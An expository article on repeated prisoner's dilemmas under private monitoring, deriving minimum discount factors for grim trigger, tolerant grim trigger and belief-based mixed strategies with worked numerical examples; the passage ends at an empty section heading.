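# Reputation and cooperation under private monitoring: how incentive constraints set a minimum discount factor

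## The game, the signals and the discount factor

Game theorists use repeated games to study people who face the same decision together again and again. A player may gain by cheating in any single meeting, but a cheat who will meet the same partner again has something to lose, and that can be enough to keep both players honest. This works only if the players care enough about the future and have some way of learning what the others did. Under private monitoring, each player gets only a noisy signal of the others' behaviour, and no one else sees that signal. Cooperation under these conditions often requires a minimum level of patience, expressed as a minimum discount factor, but sometimes no amount of patience is enough.

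Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, illustrate the problem with two traders who swap lychees for mangoes. Each decides alone whether to ship good fruit, which costs more, or poor fruit, and good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. A trader who receives bad mangoes can't tell whether the partner cheated or the fruit spoiled in transit. The partner doesn't see what arrived, and so doesn't know whether the trader has reason to suspect cheating. Neither can prove to a court what was shipped or what arrived.

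Economists came to this problem by studying cartels. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that firms that have agreed on a high price must police one another against secret discounts, and that they do so mainly by watching customers move. A firm suspects a rival of cheating when it loses more buyers to that rival than chance would explain. The other standard case is work that can't be measured objectively. In *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, Fuchs (2007) studied contracts in which only the employer sees the worker's output. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024), in *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation*, likewise assume that workers cannot see how their employers have judged them.

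### The stage game

The stage game is the single meeting that the players repeat. Bhaskar and van Damme also let their traders refuse to trade; without that option, the fruit trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates (ships good fruit) or defects (ships poor fruit), and the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l |
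| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Both g and l are positive. A player gains an extra g by defecting on a partner who cooperates, and loses l by cooperating with a partner who defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the partner does, so in a single meeting both players defect and get 0, although both would have got 1 by cooperating. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, adds the condition that g is less than 1 + l. Without it, two players who took turns exploiting each other would do at least as well, on average, as two who always cooperated.

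Any prisoner's dilemma can take this form. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subtract the mutual-defection payoff from every payoff and then divide by the difference between the mutual-cooperation and mutual-defection payoffs. This rescaling does not change what a rational player should do, and it had no detectable effect on behavior in the experiments they pooled.

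In the donation game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. Mutual cooperation pays b − c, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets b and a lone cooperator gets −c. Dividing everything by b − c gives

g = l = c/(b − c), and so g/(1 + g) = c/b.

The parameters g and l are equal here because a player who cooperates gives up c whatever the partner does. In games where they differ, the temptation to defect depends on what a player expects the partner to do, which matters once players are unsure of each other. The ratio c/b appears in the condition for how patient the players must be.

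The running example uses b = 3 and c = 1. The raw payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for a lone defector, −1 for a lone cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. Wolitzky (2024) uses the same payoffs in *Lectures 5–6* for a partnership in which each member works or shirks. Halving them gives 1, 3/2, −1/2 and 0, so g = l = 1/2. The ratio c/b is 1/3.

### Payoffs over time

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away gets weight δ², and so on. If a player earns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the normalised discounted payoff is

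(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

Multiplying the total by 1 − δ puts it on the scale of a single period. A player who earns 1 in every period has a normalised payoff of 1, whatever δ is, so long-run payoffs are directly comparable with those in the stage-game table.

The discount factor δ can also be the probability that the relationship continues after each period, with players valuing all periods alike. A payoff two periods away then counts for δ² because the players may never get there. The relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) periods on average, which is four when δ = 0.75 and ten when δ = 0.9. Experimenters use this interpretation when they end a repeated game at random with a probability that the subjects know, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe as the usual method. Wolitzky's survey also uses it for some large populations, where a player's chance of surviving to the next period replaces the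 discount factor. If players are also impatient, δ is the continuation probability multiplied by the weight they give the next period. For example, a trader who gives next season a weight of 0.95 and thinks there is an 80% chance that the trade will still exist has a δ of 0.76.

It is convenient to split the stream after its first term. If u is today's payoff and w is the normalised payoff that the player expects from tomorrow onward, the whole is worth

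(1 − δ)u + δw.

The number w is the continuation payoff. At δ = 0.75, a cooperator in the running example who expects mutual cooperation to last gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. A player who defects today and faces mutual defection forever after gets 0.25 × 1.5 + 0 = 0.375. A cooperator who is cheated today but expects mutual cooperation from tomorrow on still gets 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 = 0.625. Only a drop in w can deter a player from cheating, and an incentive constraint is the inequality that holds when the expected drop is large enough.

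### Who sees what

A monitoring structure gives the probability of each combination of signals for every combination of actions. In the fruit trade, errors run only one way, because good fruit can spoil at sea but poor fruit can't improve. The analysis is simpler if errors run both ways, as in Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 8*, where the signal shows the opposite of the action taken with probability ε. Cooperation then produces a good signal with probability 1 − ε, and defection produces one with probability ε. The difference, 1 − 2ε, is how much cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability of a good signal. It is 0.8 when ε = 0.1 and zero when ε = 1/2, where the signal carries no information about the action.

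The accuracy of the players' signals is separate from the correlation between them. Bhaskar and van Damme vary the correlation with a single parameter, written ρ here. Weather could create such correlation, since a storm that delays both ships tends to spoil both cargoes. The table gives the probabilities when both traders have shipped good fruit, with ε = 0.1 in every row except the first.

| Monitoring | Both crates arrive good | Exactly one arrives bad | Both arrive bad | Chance that the partner's crate is bad, given that one's own is |
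|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (ε = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Public (ρ = 1) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Highly correlated (ρ = 0.9) | 0.891 | 0.018 | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| Conditionally independent (ρ = 0) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Under perfect monitoring, each trader sees exactly what the other shipped. Under public monitoring, the signal may be wrong, but both see the same one. The usual example is a market price that all firms observe and that depends on every firm's output and on luck. In the fruit trade, ρ = 1 is equivalent to public monitoring as long as both ship good fruit, because each trader can work out from one crate what the other found.

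Almost-public monitoring differs slightly from this. For example, a harbour inspector might write a notice on the condition of both crates, and two clerks might each copy it for one trader, very occasionally making a mistake. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, define closeness by translating each private signal into a value of some public signal. The private monitoring is within η of the public monitoring if two conditions hold after every combination of actions. First, the probability that all players' signals translate into a given value differs by at most η from the probability of that value under public monitoring. Second, a player whose own signal translates into that value assigns probability at least 1 − η to everyone else's signals doing so too. They also assume that every public signal is possible whatever the players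 do, which two-way errors guarantee. The third row of the table covers only mutual cooperation, whereas the definition covers every combination of actions.

With conditionally independent signals, one player's signal carries no information about the other's once the actions are given. A trader who has shipped good fruit thinks it 90% likely that it arrived in good condition, even after finding rotten mangoes in the crate that came back. More accurate signals don't help. At ε = 0.01, a trader who receives a bad crate thinks there is only a 1% chance that the partner did too, so signals can be almost perfect without being close to public. Most of the trouble with private signals arises because a player who sees a bad one has so little reason to think that the partner expects a punishment. The signals are independent only once the actions are given. If the partner sometimes ships poor fruit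 on purpose, a bad crate is evidence of what the partner did, which may in turn help predict what happens next.

The standard model assumes that a player's realised payoff depends only on the player's own action and own signal, so the traders can't learn more from their profits than from their crates. The payoffs in the stage-game table are then averages over the signals. In the running example with ε = 0.1, a good crate must be worth 3.375 to the buyer and a bad one −0.375, since these values average 3 when the partner ships good fruit and 0 when the partner ships poor fruit. With ε = 0.2 they become 4 and −1. A comparison across error rates that keeps b and c fixed therefore implicitly changes what each crate is worth, a caveat Wolitzky raises in his lectures.

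### Histories, strategies and equilibrium

A player's private history is the record of their own actions and signals in every period so far. With two actions and two signals, each period has four possible entries, so there are more than a million possible private histories after ten periods. A strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after every private history. Under public monitoring, the players can agree to ignore the private part of their histories and act only on the shared signals, so each always knows what the other will do next if neither randomises. Under private monitoring, they have no shared signals to act on. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the subject's mathematical complexity to this lack of common information.

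In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to a different strategy while the others keep to theirs. This condition compares whole plans before play begins, so an equilibrium can include a threat that a player would not want to carry out if the occasion arose. Sequential equilibrium rules out such threats. It requires that after every private history, including those that should never occur if everyone follows the plan, the rest of a player's strategy is the best choice given what the player then believes about the others' histories. The player forms those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. When the rule doesn't apply because something supposedly impossible has happened, the player reasons as if somebody had made a very unlikely slip.

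When signals can err in both directions, any sequence of signals can occur by chance. A history then falls outside the plan only if the player has personally departed from it, so the extra requirement adds less than it does under perfect monitoring.

Defecting after every history is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma under either definition, for every δ and every monitoring structure. A minimum discount factor therefore marks where a given kind of cooperation becomes possible, but players with a higher δ may still defect.

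### Three meanings of reputation

In everyday speech, a reputation is whatever leads people to expect past behavior to continue. In the models, "reputation" refers to quite different ways of producing that expectation.

Between two fixed partners, a reputation is a standing that one assigns to the other based on private signals. One trader might treat the partner as "good" and ship good fruit, then after a bad crate switch to "bad" with some probability and ship poor fruit for a while. The partner can only guess at this standing. It is part of the trader's strategy, not a belief about the partner's character. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, call this use of "reputation" the interpretive approach and say that the word adds nothing to the formal analysis.

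Strangers who will meet only once have no shared past, so they have to rely on other information about each other. An eBay buyer, for example, looks at the ratings other buyers gave the seller. Wolitzky's survey calls such information a record; other authors use "status", "state" or "standing" for much the same thing. The contents of a record matter, because a list of someone's past defections doesn't show whether they cheated honest partners or punished dishonest ones. If there is no shared record and each onlooker forms a private opinion from what they happened to see or hear, two onlookers can hold opposite views of the same person.

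Reputation can also mean a belief about what type of player someone is. Mailath and Samuelson's example is a firm that sells to a new customer each period and chooses high or low effort. If customers are certain that the firm is an ordinary profit-seeker, a long run of high effort gives them no logical reason to expect more, because the remaining game is the same as the original one. But if there is a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, which always makes a high effort regardless of profit, each high effort that customers did not expect makes this type seem more likely. An ordinary firm can therefore imitate the commitment type, at some cost in the early periods, until customers expect high effort and buy accordingly.

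## How an incentive constraint sets a minimum discount factor

Suppose that a player expects the partner to cooperate today. The signal is good with probability p if the player cooperates too, and with probability q if the player defects. The player's continuation payoff is H after a good signal and L after a bad one. Cooperating is then worth

(1 − δ) + δ[pH + (1 − p)L],

and defecting is worth

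(1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[qH + (1 − q)L].

Subtracting one from the other gives the incentive constraint. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ × (p − q) × (H − L).

The left side is the gain from defecting, g, multiplied by the weight on today's payoff. If the player expected the partner to defect, l would replace g. On the right side, p − q is how much cooperating raises the chance of a good signal, which is 1 under perfect monitoring and 1 − 2ε with two-way errors. H − L is the continuation gap, the difference in value between good and bad standing. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, finds the same three ingredients in Green and Porter's 1984 cartel model: the short-term gain, the extra risk of triggering a punishment, and the severity of that punishment.

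Solving for the discount factor gives

δ ≥ g / [g + (p − q)(H − L)].

In the running example, where g = 1/2, an error rate of 0.1 makes p − q equal to 0.8. The discount factor δ must then be at least 0.385 if the continuation gap is 1, and at least 0.556 if the gap is 1/2.

These are not yet minimum discount factors, because the players can't freely choose the gap between H and L. The gap depends on the strategy, since a short punishment lowers a player's payoff less than a long one. It also depends on the error rate, since errors sometimes trigger punishments between honest players, which lowers the value of good standing. It often depends on δ too, because H and L are discounted sums. Finding the minimum for a given strategy requires calculating H and L, substituting them into the inequality and solving again for δ.

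With discounting, if a player can never gain by departing from the plan once and then returning to it, the player can't gain from a series of defections either. If a long series were profitable, some finite part of it would be too, because payoffs far in the future add almost nothing to the total. The last departure in that finite part is either profitable by itself or can be dropped without loss, in which case the same argument applies to the one before it.

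### Grim trigger under perfect monitoring

Under grim trigger, both players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on both defect forever. With perfect monitoring p = 1 and q = 0. Good standing is worth 1 and bad standing 0, so the gap is 1 and the constraint becomes (1 − δ)g ≤ δ, or

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the donation game, the minimum discount factor is c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example. At exactly δ = 1/3, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. If δ is the probability that the relationship continues, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough to sustain cooperation between the players.

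Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, works through the case g = l = 1, where the minimum is 1/2, and then shows that the players would carry out the punishment. Once somebody has defected, a player's partner will defect in every later period whatever the player does, so the player's best response is to defect too. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, give the threshold for any stage game as M/(M + m), where M is the largest one-period gain from deviating and m is the smallest per-period loss from the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, M is g and m is 1.

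No other strategy sustains cooperation in every period at a lower δ. A player who always defects never gets less than 0, so no punishment can be harsher than grim trigger's. Gentler punishments require more patience. If both players defect for T periods after a defection and then start cooperating again, the gap is 1 − δ^T, and the constraint becomes

δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ g.

In the running example, a one-period punishment needs a δ of at least 0.5, and a two-period punishment needs at least 0.366. When g is 1 or more, one period of punishment is too short at any δ below 1.

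### A partnership with a noisy public result

Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, analyse a fixed partnership with a noisy public signal, mainly as a benchmark for their model of a large community. The two partners undertake a joint project each period, and both see whether it succeeds. It succeeds with probability p if both cooperate and with probability q = 0 if either defects. A success proves that both cooperated, but a failure may be bad luck. A player who expects the partner to defect can't make the project succeed and therefore defects too. If neither player randomises, the partners either both cooperate or both defect in equilibrium.

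Suppose that they use grim trigger and stop cooperating at the first failure. Good standing is then worth

V = (1 − δ) + δpV, which gives V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δp).

Bad standing is worth 0, so V is also the continuation gap. It is less than 1, and it depends on both p and δ. Putting it into the constraint (1 − δ)g ≤ δpV and solving gives

δ ≥ g/[(1 + g)p].

With g = 1/2 and p = 0.9, the minimum discount factor is 0.370. Assuming a gap of 1 would have given 0.357, which is too low.

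Grim trigger wastes a lot of cooperation when the players are patient. Honest partners fail once in ten projects on average, so their cooperation lasts about ten periods whatever δ is. A player with δ = 0.99 cares mostly about later periods, when both players defect. As Wolitzky shows in his lectures, the payoff from grim trigger falls to 0 as δ approaches 1.

Tolerant grim trigger softens the punishment. After a failure, the players consult a random draw that both can see. With probability φ they stop cooperating forever, and otherwise they carry on as if the project had succeeded. Because both see the result and the draw, they always stop at the same time. Good standing is now worth

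V = (1 − δ) + δ[1 − φ(1 − p)]V.

A defection makes failure certain, which raises its probability by p, and each failure costs φV on average. The incentive constraint is therefore

(1 − δ)g ≤ δpφV.

The best φ is the smallest one that still deters defection, because every unnecessary breakdown lowers V. At that φ the constraint holds with equality, so δφV = (1 − δ)g/p. Substituting this into the equation for V and dividing by 1 − δ leaves

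V = 1 − (1 − p)g/p.

The constraint also gives φ = (1 − δ)g/(δpV). Since φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, which requires δ ≥ g/[(1 + g)p]. Tolerance does not change this minimum discount factor, because players at the threshold must set φ = 1, which is ordinary grim trigger. Above the threshold, tolerance makes a large difference to payoffs. The table uses g = 1/2 and p = 0.9.

| δ | Smallest φ that deters defection | Payoff with tolerant grim trigger | Payoff with grim trigger |
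|---|---|---|---|
| 0.370 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.944 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.944 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.944 | 0.092 |

Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that no pure-strategy equilibrium of this partnership has a payoff above 0.944 at any δ. A player using a pure strategy never randomises between actions, but may respond to the public draw. The two players' payoffs always rise and fall together here, and any moderate punishment is equivalent to some chance of the worst one, permanent defection. The players therefore lose nothing by using only the best and worst continuations.

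Instead of using a random draw, the players can punish every failure for a fixed number of periods, as the firms do in Green and Porter's cartel. A one-period punishment requires a δ of at least 0.588, a two-period punishment 0.416 and a three-period punishment 0.384. At its minimum δ, each of these strategies also gives a payoff of 0.944.

The players earn the full 0.944 only if they match φ to their discount factor. Suppose they know only that δ is at least 0.5 and set φ = 0.588 to be safe. If δ is actually 0.9, they still have an equilibrium, but they earn only 0.654.

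### How noise raises the threshold

With noise, the minimum discount factor in this partnership is the perfect-monitoring threshold divided by p. In the running example, it rises from 0.333 without noise to 0.476 at p = 0.7 and 0.667 at p = 0.5. It reaches 1 when p falls to g/(1 + g), which is 1/3 in this example, and the best payoff reaches 0 at the same point. If honest partners succeed no more than a third of the time, pure strategies cannot support cooperation, however patient the partners are.

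The formulas change only slightly if projects sometimes succeed despite a defection. If the success probability is q whenever at least one partner defects, the minimum discount factor for tolerant grim trigger is g/[(1 + g)p − q] and its best payoff is 1 − (1 − p)g/(p − q). For a public signal that is wrong with probability ε in either direction, p = 1 − ε and q = ε. At ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.4 and the best payoff is 0.938. At ε = 0.2, the minimum is 0.5 and the best payoff is 0.833. Tolerant grim trigger fails at ε = 0.4, although the signal is still right 60% of the time.

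A high δ also may not make cooperation possible if it comes from short periods. Players who meet more often discount less between meetings, but they also learn less from each one. Manea and Wolitzky both present this point, which Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce made in 1991. Suppose that successes arrive once a year on average while both partners work, and once in ten years otherwise. If the partners review their results annually, then p = 0.63 and q = 0.10, and they can cooperate if their annual δ is at least 0.586. If they review weekly, the chance of a success in any week is about 2% even when both work, so a week without one is almost no evidence of shirking, and tolerant grim trigger fails at every δ.

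Weekly reviews work when the signals are bad news, such as accidents. If accidents happen once every ten years while both partners take care and once a year otherwise, the minimum weekly discount factor δ is 0.969, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.19 on payoffs a year away.

### What patience does not recover

Even when the discount factor is above the threshold, noise lowers the players' payoffs by (1 − p)g/(p − q) per period. To deter a defection, a bad signal must lead to an expected punishment equivalent to losing at least g/(p − q) in today's payoff. Honest players receive a bad signal with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is the product of the two. This loss doesn't depend on the discount factor. More patient players can forgive more failures, but they lose more value from each breakdown, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

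Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found such a loss in a partnership where players choose how hard to work. The venture succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to 1. Each partner gets 1 from a success, and choosing effort *a* reduces that partner's payoff by *ka*². With *k* = 2.8, each partner earns 0.268 in equilibrium when they play once, and could earn 0.357 if both chose the efficient effort. In the repeated game, the partners' average payoff in a pure-strategy equilibrium can't exceed 0.300 for any δ below 1.

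In the best equilibrium there, each partner supplies an effort of 1/2, more than the efficient 0.357, until the first failure. Success is certain if both comply, so there are no false alarms and any failure proves that somebody slacked. Players who do not discount the future could reach full efficiency, so equilibrium payoffs jump at δ = 1 instead of approaching the efficient level gradually.

Randomising between cooperation and defection can recover a little of the loss. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers a public signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. A defection lowers the probability of a good signal by only 0.1 when the partner cooperates but by 0.7 when the partner defects, so occasional defections make cheating easier to detect. In the running example, very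 patient players can earn at most 0.5 each in a symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, and randomising raises this to 0.521.

However, players randomise willingly only if both actions are worth exactly the same to them, so rewards must be tuned to the precise value of δ. Cavounidis and colleagues show that this kind of play breaks down if the players know only that δ is high. For cooperation based on strict incentives, the players only need to know that δ is above the threshold.

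### Public signals that show who cheated

The loss arises because a failed project is equally bad news about both partners, so they can respond only by punishing both. If the public signals show which player probably cheated, the players can shift value from the suspect to the other player instead of destroying it. Suppose a harbour inspector publicly grades each trader's crate separately, and each grade is correct 90% of the time. In a version that Wolitzky analyses, a player with a bad grade pays the other a fine, and both defect forever if anyone refuses to pay. In the raw payoffs of the running example, cheating saves 1 and raises the chance of a bad grade by 0.8, so a fine of 1.25 is enough to deter it. Honest traders pay and receive fines equally often, so both keep the full cooperative payoff of 2. They must be patient enough to pay a fine when they owe one, which requires a δ of at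 least 0.385. The general inequality gives the same number when the continuation gap is 1, because no cooperation is lost to bad luck.

Players who can't exchange money can use future play instead, with the suspect cooperating for a while as the other defects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that with suitable public signals, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others can hold them down to. Their central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. With two actions each, this takes at least three possible public signals, so a report of success or failure is not enough. The theorem shows that a sufficient δ below 1 exists but does not give its value. If the signals barely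 distinguish one player's deviations from the other's, continuation payoffs must vary widely, and δ may have to be very close to 1.

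## Why private signals weaken punishment, and how randomising can restore it

When signals are public, both partners know when a punishment has started, but when signals are private, a player who sees a bad one has to guess whether the partner also expects a punishment. Wolitzky studies this problem in a two-period game. In the first period, the players face the prisoner's dilemma of the running example with its raw payoffs, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3. In the second, each player chooses "good" or "bad". They get 3 each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad, and 0 each if their choices differ. This second game represents the rest of a long relationship, which may continue on good terms, on bad terms, or with one partner acting as if terms are good and the other as if they are bad.

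Under perfect monitoring, the players can cooperate, then choose good if both cooperated and bad otherwise. A player who defects gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so the threat deters defection if δ is at least 1/2. The threat is also credible, because a player who expects the partner to choose bad does best by choosing bad too.

Now suppose that each player's signal is wrong with probability 0.1 and that the signals are conditionally independent. The players try the same plan, choosing good after a good signal and bad after a bad one. A player who has cooperated and then gets a bad signal knows from the plan that the partner cooperated too, so the signal must be an error. The partner saw a good signal with probability 0.9 and, if so, will choose good. The player's expected payoff is then 2.7 from choosing good and 0.1 from choosing bad, so the player ignores the signal. The partner can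 foresee this and defect without being punished.

A player is willing to punish only if the partner is at least 75% likely to choose bad as well. More accurate signals make this less likely, but correlation between the players' signals makes it more likely. If there is a 91% chance that the partner also saw a bad signal, choosing bad is worth 0.91 and choosing good is worth 0.27, so the player punishes.

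The inference a player draws from a bad signal therefore changes abruptly when monitoring becomes even slightly noisy. Under perfect monitoring, a bad signal proves that the partner defected. If errors are possible, however unlikely, a player who is certain that the partner cooperated will always attribute the signal to error.

### Matsushima's theorem

Matsushima extended this argument to infinitely repeated games in 1991. In the form that Wolitzky gives, the theorem covers any stage game with a single Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies, and has four further conditions:

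- The signals are conditionally independent.
- Every signal is possible whatever the players do (full support).
- The players use pure strategies.
- If two private histories give a player the same beliefs about what the partner has seen, the player behaves the same way after both (independence of irrelevant information).

The only equilibrium that meets these conditions is the stage-game equilibrium played in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players always defect. The theorem holds at every discount factor below 1, so even very patient players can't sustain cooperation with strategies in this class.

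The proof starts with the first period. Because the strategies are pure, each player knows what the partner did if the partner followed the plan. Conditional independence means that the player's own signal then carries no information about the partner's signal. Under full support, any signal could have arisen by chance, so a player never has to conclude that the partner departed from the plan. A player's beliefs are therefore the same after a good signal and a bad one, and the condition on irrelevant information makes later behaviour the same too. Since nobody will react to what happens in the first period, each player chooses the best action for that period alone, so they must play the stage-game equilibrium. The same argument then applies to the second period and each one after it.

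Each way of restoring cooperation drops one of these conditions. Signals can be correlated, or players can randomise so that nobody is certain what their partner did. Belief-free strategies drop the condition on irrelevant information. Players are willing to respond to uninformative signals because they are indifferent between the possible responses.

### Signals that are almost public

If signals are nearly public, a player who sees a bad one has good reason to think that the partner saw one too, so some strategies still work. Mailath and Morris start from an equilibrium under public monitoring in which every incentive is strict, so small changes in beliefs don't alter the best action. This equilibrium survives under almost-public monitoring if, after every history, each player is nearly certain that the others are at the same stage of the plan.

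Bounded recall guarantees that players can be confident they are acting on the same information, provided errors are rare enough. Suppose two traders act only on the last three notices their clerks copied for them. Each can then be confident that the other has read the same three notices, whatever happened before. An old copying mistake stops mattering because neither trader still acts on that notice.

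Grim trigger has no such limit, because one bad signal changes a player's behaviour forever. Suppose a trader reads a bad notice, starts defecting and then reads a long run of good ones. If good notices are more likely when one trader cooperates than when neither does, the run is evidence that the partner is still cooperating and that the first notice was a copying error. The trader would now rather cooperate than keep punishing. For some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Mailath and Morris find that grim trigger is not an equilibrium under any private monitoring that is close to public, however rare the copying errors.

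Mailath and Morris prove a broader result for strategies with a finite number of states in which early signals can have lasting effects. If the private signals are varied enough in what they imply about other players' signals, such strategies stop being equilibria, subject to some technical conditions. Restricting players to bounded recall may lower the payoffs they can attain, however. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota in which limiting memory, and requiring both players to act alike after every public history, sharply reduces attainable payoffs in some prisoner's dilemmas. How much bounded recall lowers payoffs in general was an open question when they wrote.

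### Making a bad signal informative

With independent signals, the players can make a bad signal informative by sometimes defecting at the start. Bhaskar and van Damme put this as "cooperation requires defection", because a player has no reason to believe a bad signal if nobody ever defects.

In the two-period game, randomising restores the incentive to punish but gives the players a low payoff. Each player either cooperates and then follows the signal, with probability μ, or defects and then chooses bad. If errors are very rare and the players do not discount the second period, they are indifferent between these plans when μ = 1/2. A bad signal almost certainly means that the partner defected, so punishing is worthwhile. But each player expects only 2.5 in total, less than the 3 they would get by both defecting and then both choosing good.

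A public random event, which economists call a sunspot, can fix this. Suppose that after the first period the players act on their signals with probability 0.55, and otherwise both choose good whatever they saw. The milder threat makes defecting more attractive, so each player must be more confident that the partner will cooperate before cooperating too. The indifference point rises to μ = 0.91 and the expected total to 4.63, against a maximum of 5. Bhaskar and van Damme find the same pattern in their two-period fruit trade. Their mixed equilibrium stays well short of the efficient outcome even as errors vanish, and adding a sunspot closes the gap.

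Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, studied the infinitely repeated game with players who each make a single, private random choice between grim trigger and permanent defection. Sekiguchi showed that patient players can come close to full cooperation if signals are accurate enough and the stage-game payoffs satisfy a restriction. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, removed the payoff restriction by working out what a player should do at every possible belief about the partner.

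If errors are vanishingly rare, the two strategies give the player choosing the row these payoffs:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1 | −(1 − δ)l |
| **Always defect** | (1 − δ)(1 + g) | 0 |

Suppose that a player thinks the partner is playing grim trigger with probability μ. Against grim trigger, playing it too is better than defecting by 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g), which simplifies to δ(1 + g) − g. Against a permanent defector it is worse by (1 − δ)l. The player is indifferent when

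μ[δ(1 + g) − g] = (1 − μ)(1 − δ)l,

which gives

μ* = (1 − δ)l / [(1 − δ)l + δ(1 + g) − g].

In the running example, μ* is 0.75 at δ = 0.4, so each player starts with grim trigger three times out of four. μ* is also the threshold for later play. A player should cooperate if they think the partner is more than 75% likely to be on grim trigger, and defect if they think it is less likely.

### Why the discount factor has an upper limit too

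For μ* to be below 1, δ must be greater than g/(1 + g), the threshold for grim trigger under perfect monitoring.

The upper limit comes from the need to carry out the punishment. After cooperating and seeing a good signal, a player's belief changes from μ to

μ(1 − ε)² / [μ(1 − ε) + (1 − μ)ε],

and after cooperating and seeing a bad one it changes to

με(1 − ε) / [με + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)].

These are Bhaskar and Obara's formulas for independent errors. One factor of 1 − ε in each numerator allows for the chance that the partner has just received a false bad signal and is about to start defecting.

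First-period signals are very informative. At δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the indifference point is 0.775 once the errors are included in the payoffs. A good signal raises the belief from that point to 0.987, and a bad one lowers it to 0.033. The hard case is a bad signal after a long run of good ones. The partner is then almost certainly not a permanent defector, so either this signal is wrong or the partner got a false bad signal last period and started defecting today. Each explanation has a probability of about ε, so the player thinks the chance that the partner will still cooperate is slightly below one half.

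The player must prefer to defect at that belief. Bhaskar and Obara therefore require the indifference point to be above 1/2. Substituting the formula for μ* turns this into a limit on patience when errors are vanishingly rare:

g/(1 + g) < δ < (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

In the running example, the window of discount factors runs from 1/3 to 1/2. A player more patient than this who sees a bad signal after long cooperation would risk being cheated once more rather than give up a relationship that still has an even chance of surviving. Players would therefore ignore such signals, and the plan would fail.

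The window moves up when there is more noise, as the next table shows for the running example. The table lists the payoffs at the lower and upper ends of the window.

| Error rate ε | Belief after a long run of good signals | Belief after one bad signal following that run | Range of δ | Payoff at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.333–0.500 | 1.00 and 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.49 | 0.342–0.514 | 0.98 and 0.36 |
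| 0.05 | 0.947 | 0.46 | 0.384–0.577 | 0.89 and 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.888 | 0.42 | 0.448–0.674 | 0.77 and 0.22 |

The lower end rises because errors cut honest cooperation short and so make it less valuable. The upper end rises partly because a bad signal after a long run leaves the player more pessimistic. Payoffs are highest at the lower end, where μ* is large and few players start as defectors. Private signals perform worse than public ones here. At ε = 0.1, a public signal with the same error rate lets tolerant grim trigger work from δ = 0.4 with a payoff of 0.94.

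If errors tend to affect both players at the same time, the players may not need to randomise. A bad signal then suggests that the partner has seen one too and is about to defect, so both can start with grim trigger for certain. With independent errors, this fails at every δ. At ε = 0.1, a player who was certain that the partner started with grim trigger still believes, after a first bad signal, that the partner is 90% likely to cooperate. After a long run of good signals, that belief is lower, at 88.8%. Anyone willing to defect at the first bad signal would therefore also want to defect after a long run of good ones.

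Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extends the construction to larger groups. With three or more players, someone who suspects a single defector may keep cooperating to stop defection from spreading. Obara uses a harsh form of grim trigger, in which a player starts defecting after one bad signal about anyone, and assumes that the probability of any set of signals depends only on how many errors it contains. A player who sees a bad signal then thinks it likely that others have seen one too, and so defects. Mixing this strategy with permanent defection comes close to full cooperation for some range of discount factors when signals are almost perfect.

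### Extending cooperation to more patient players

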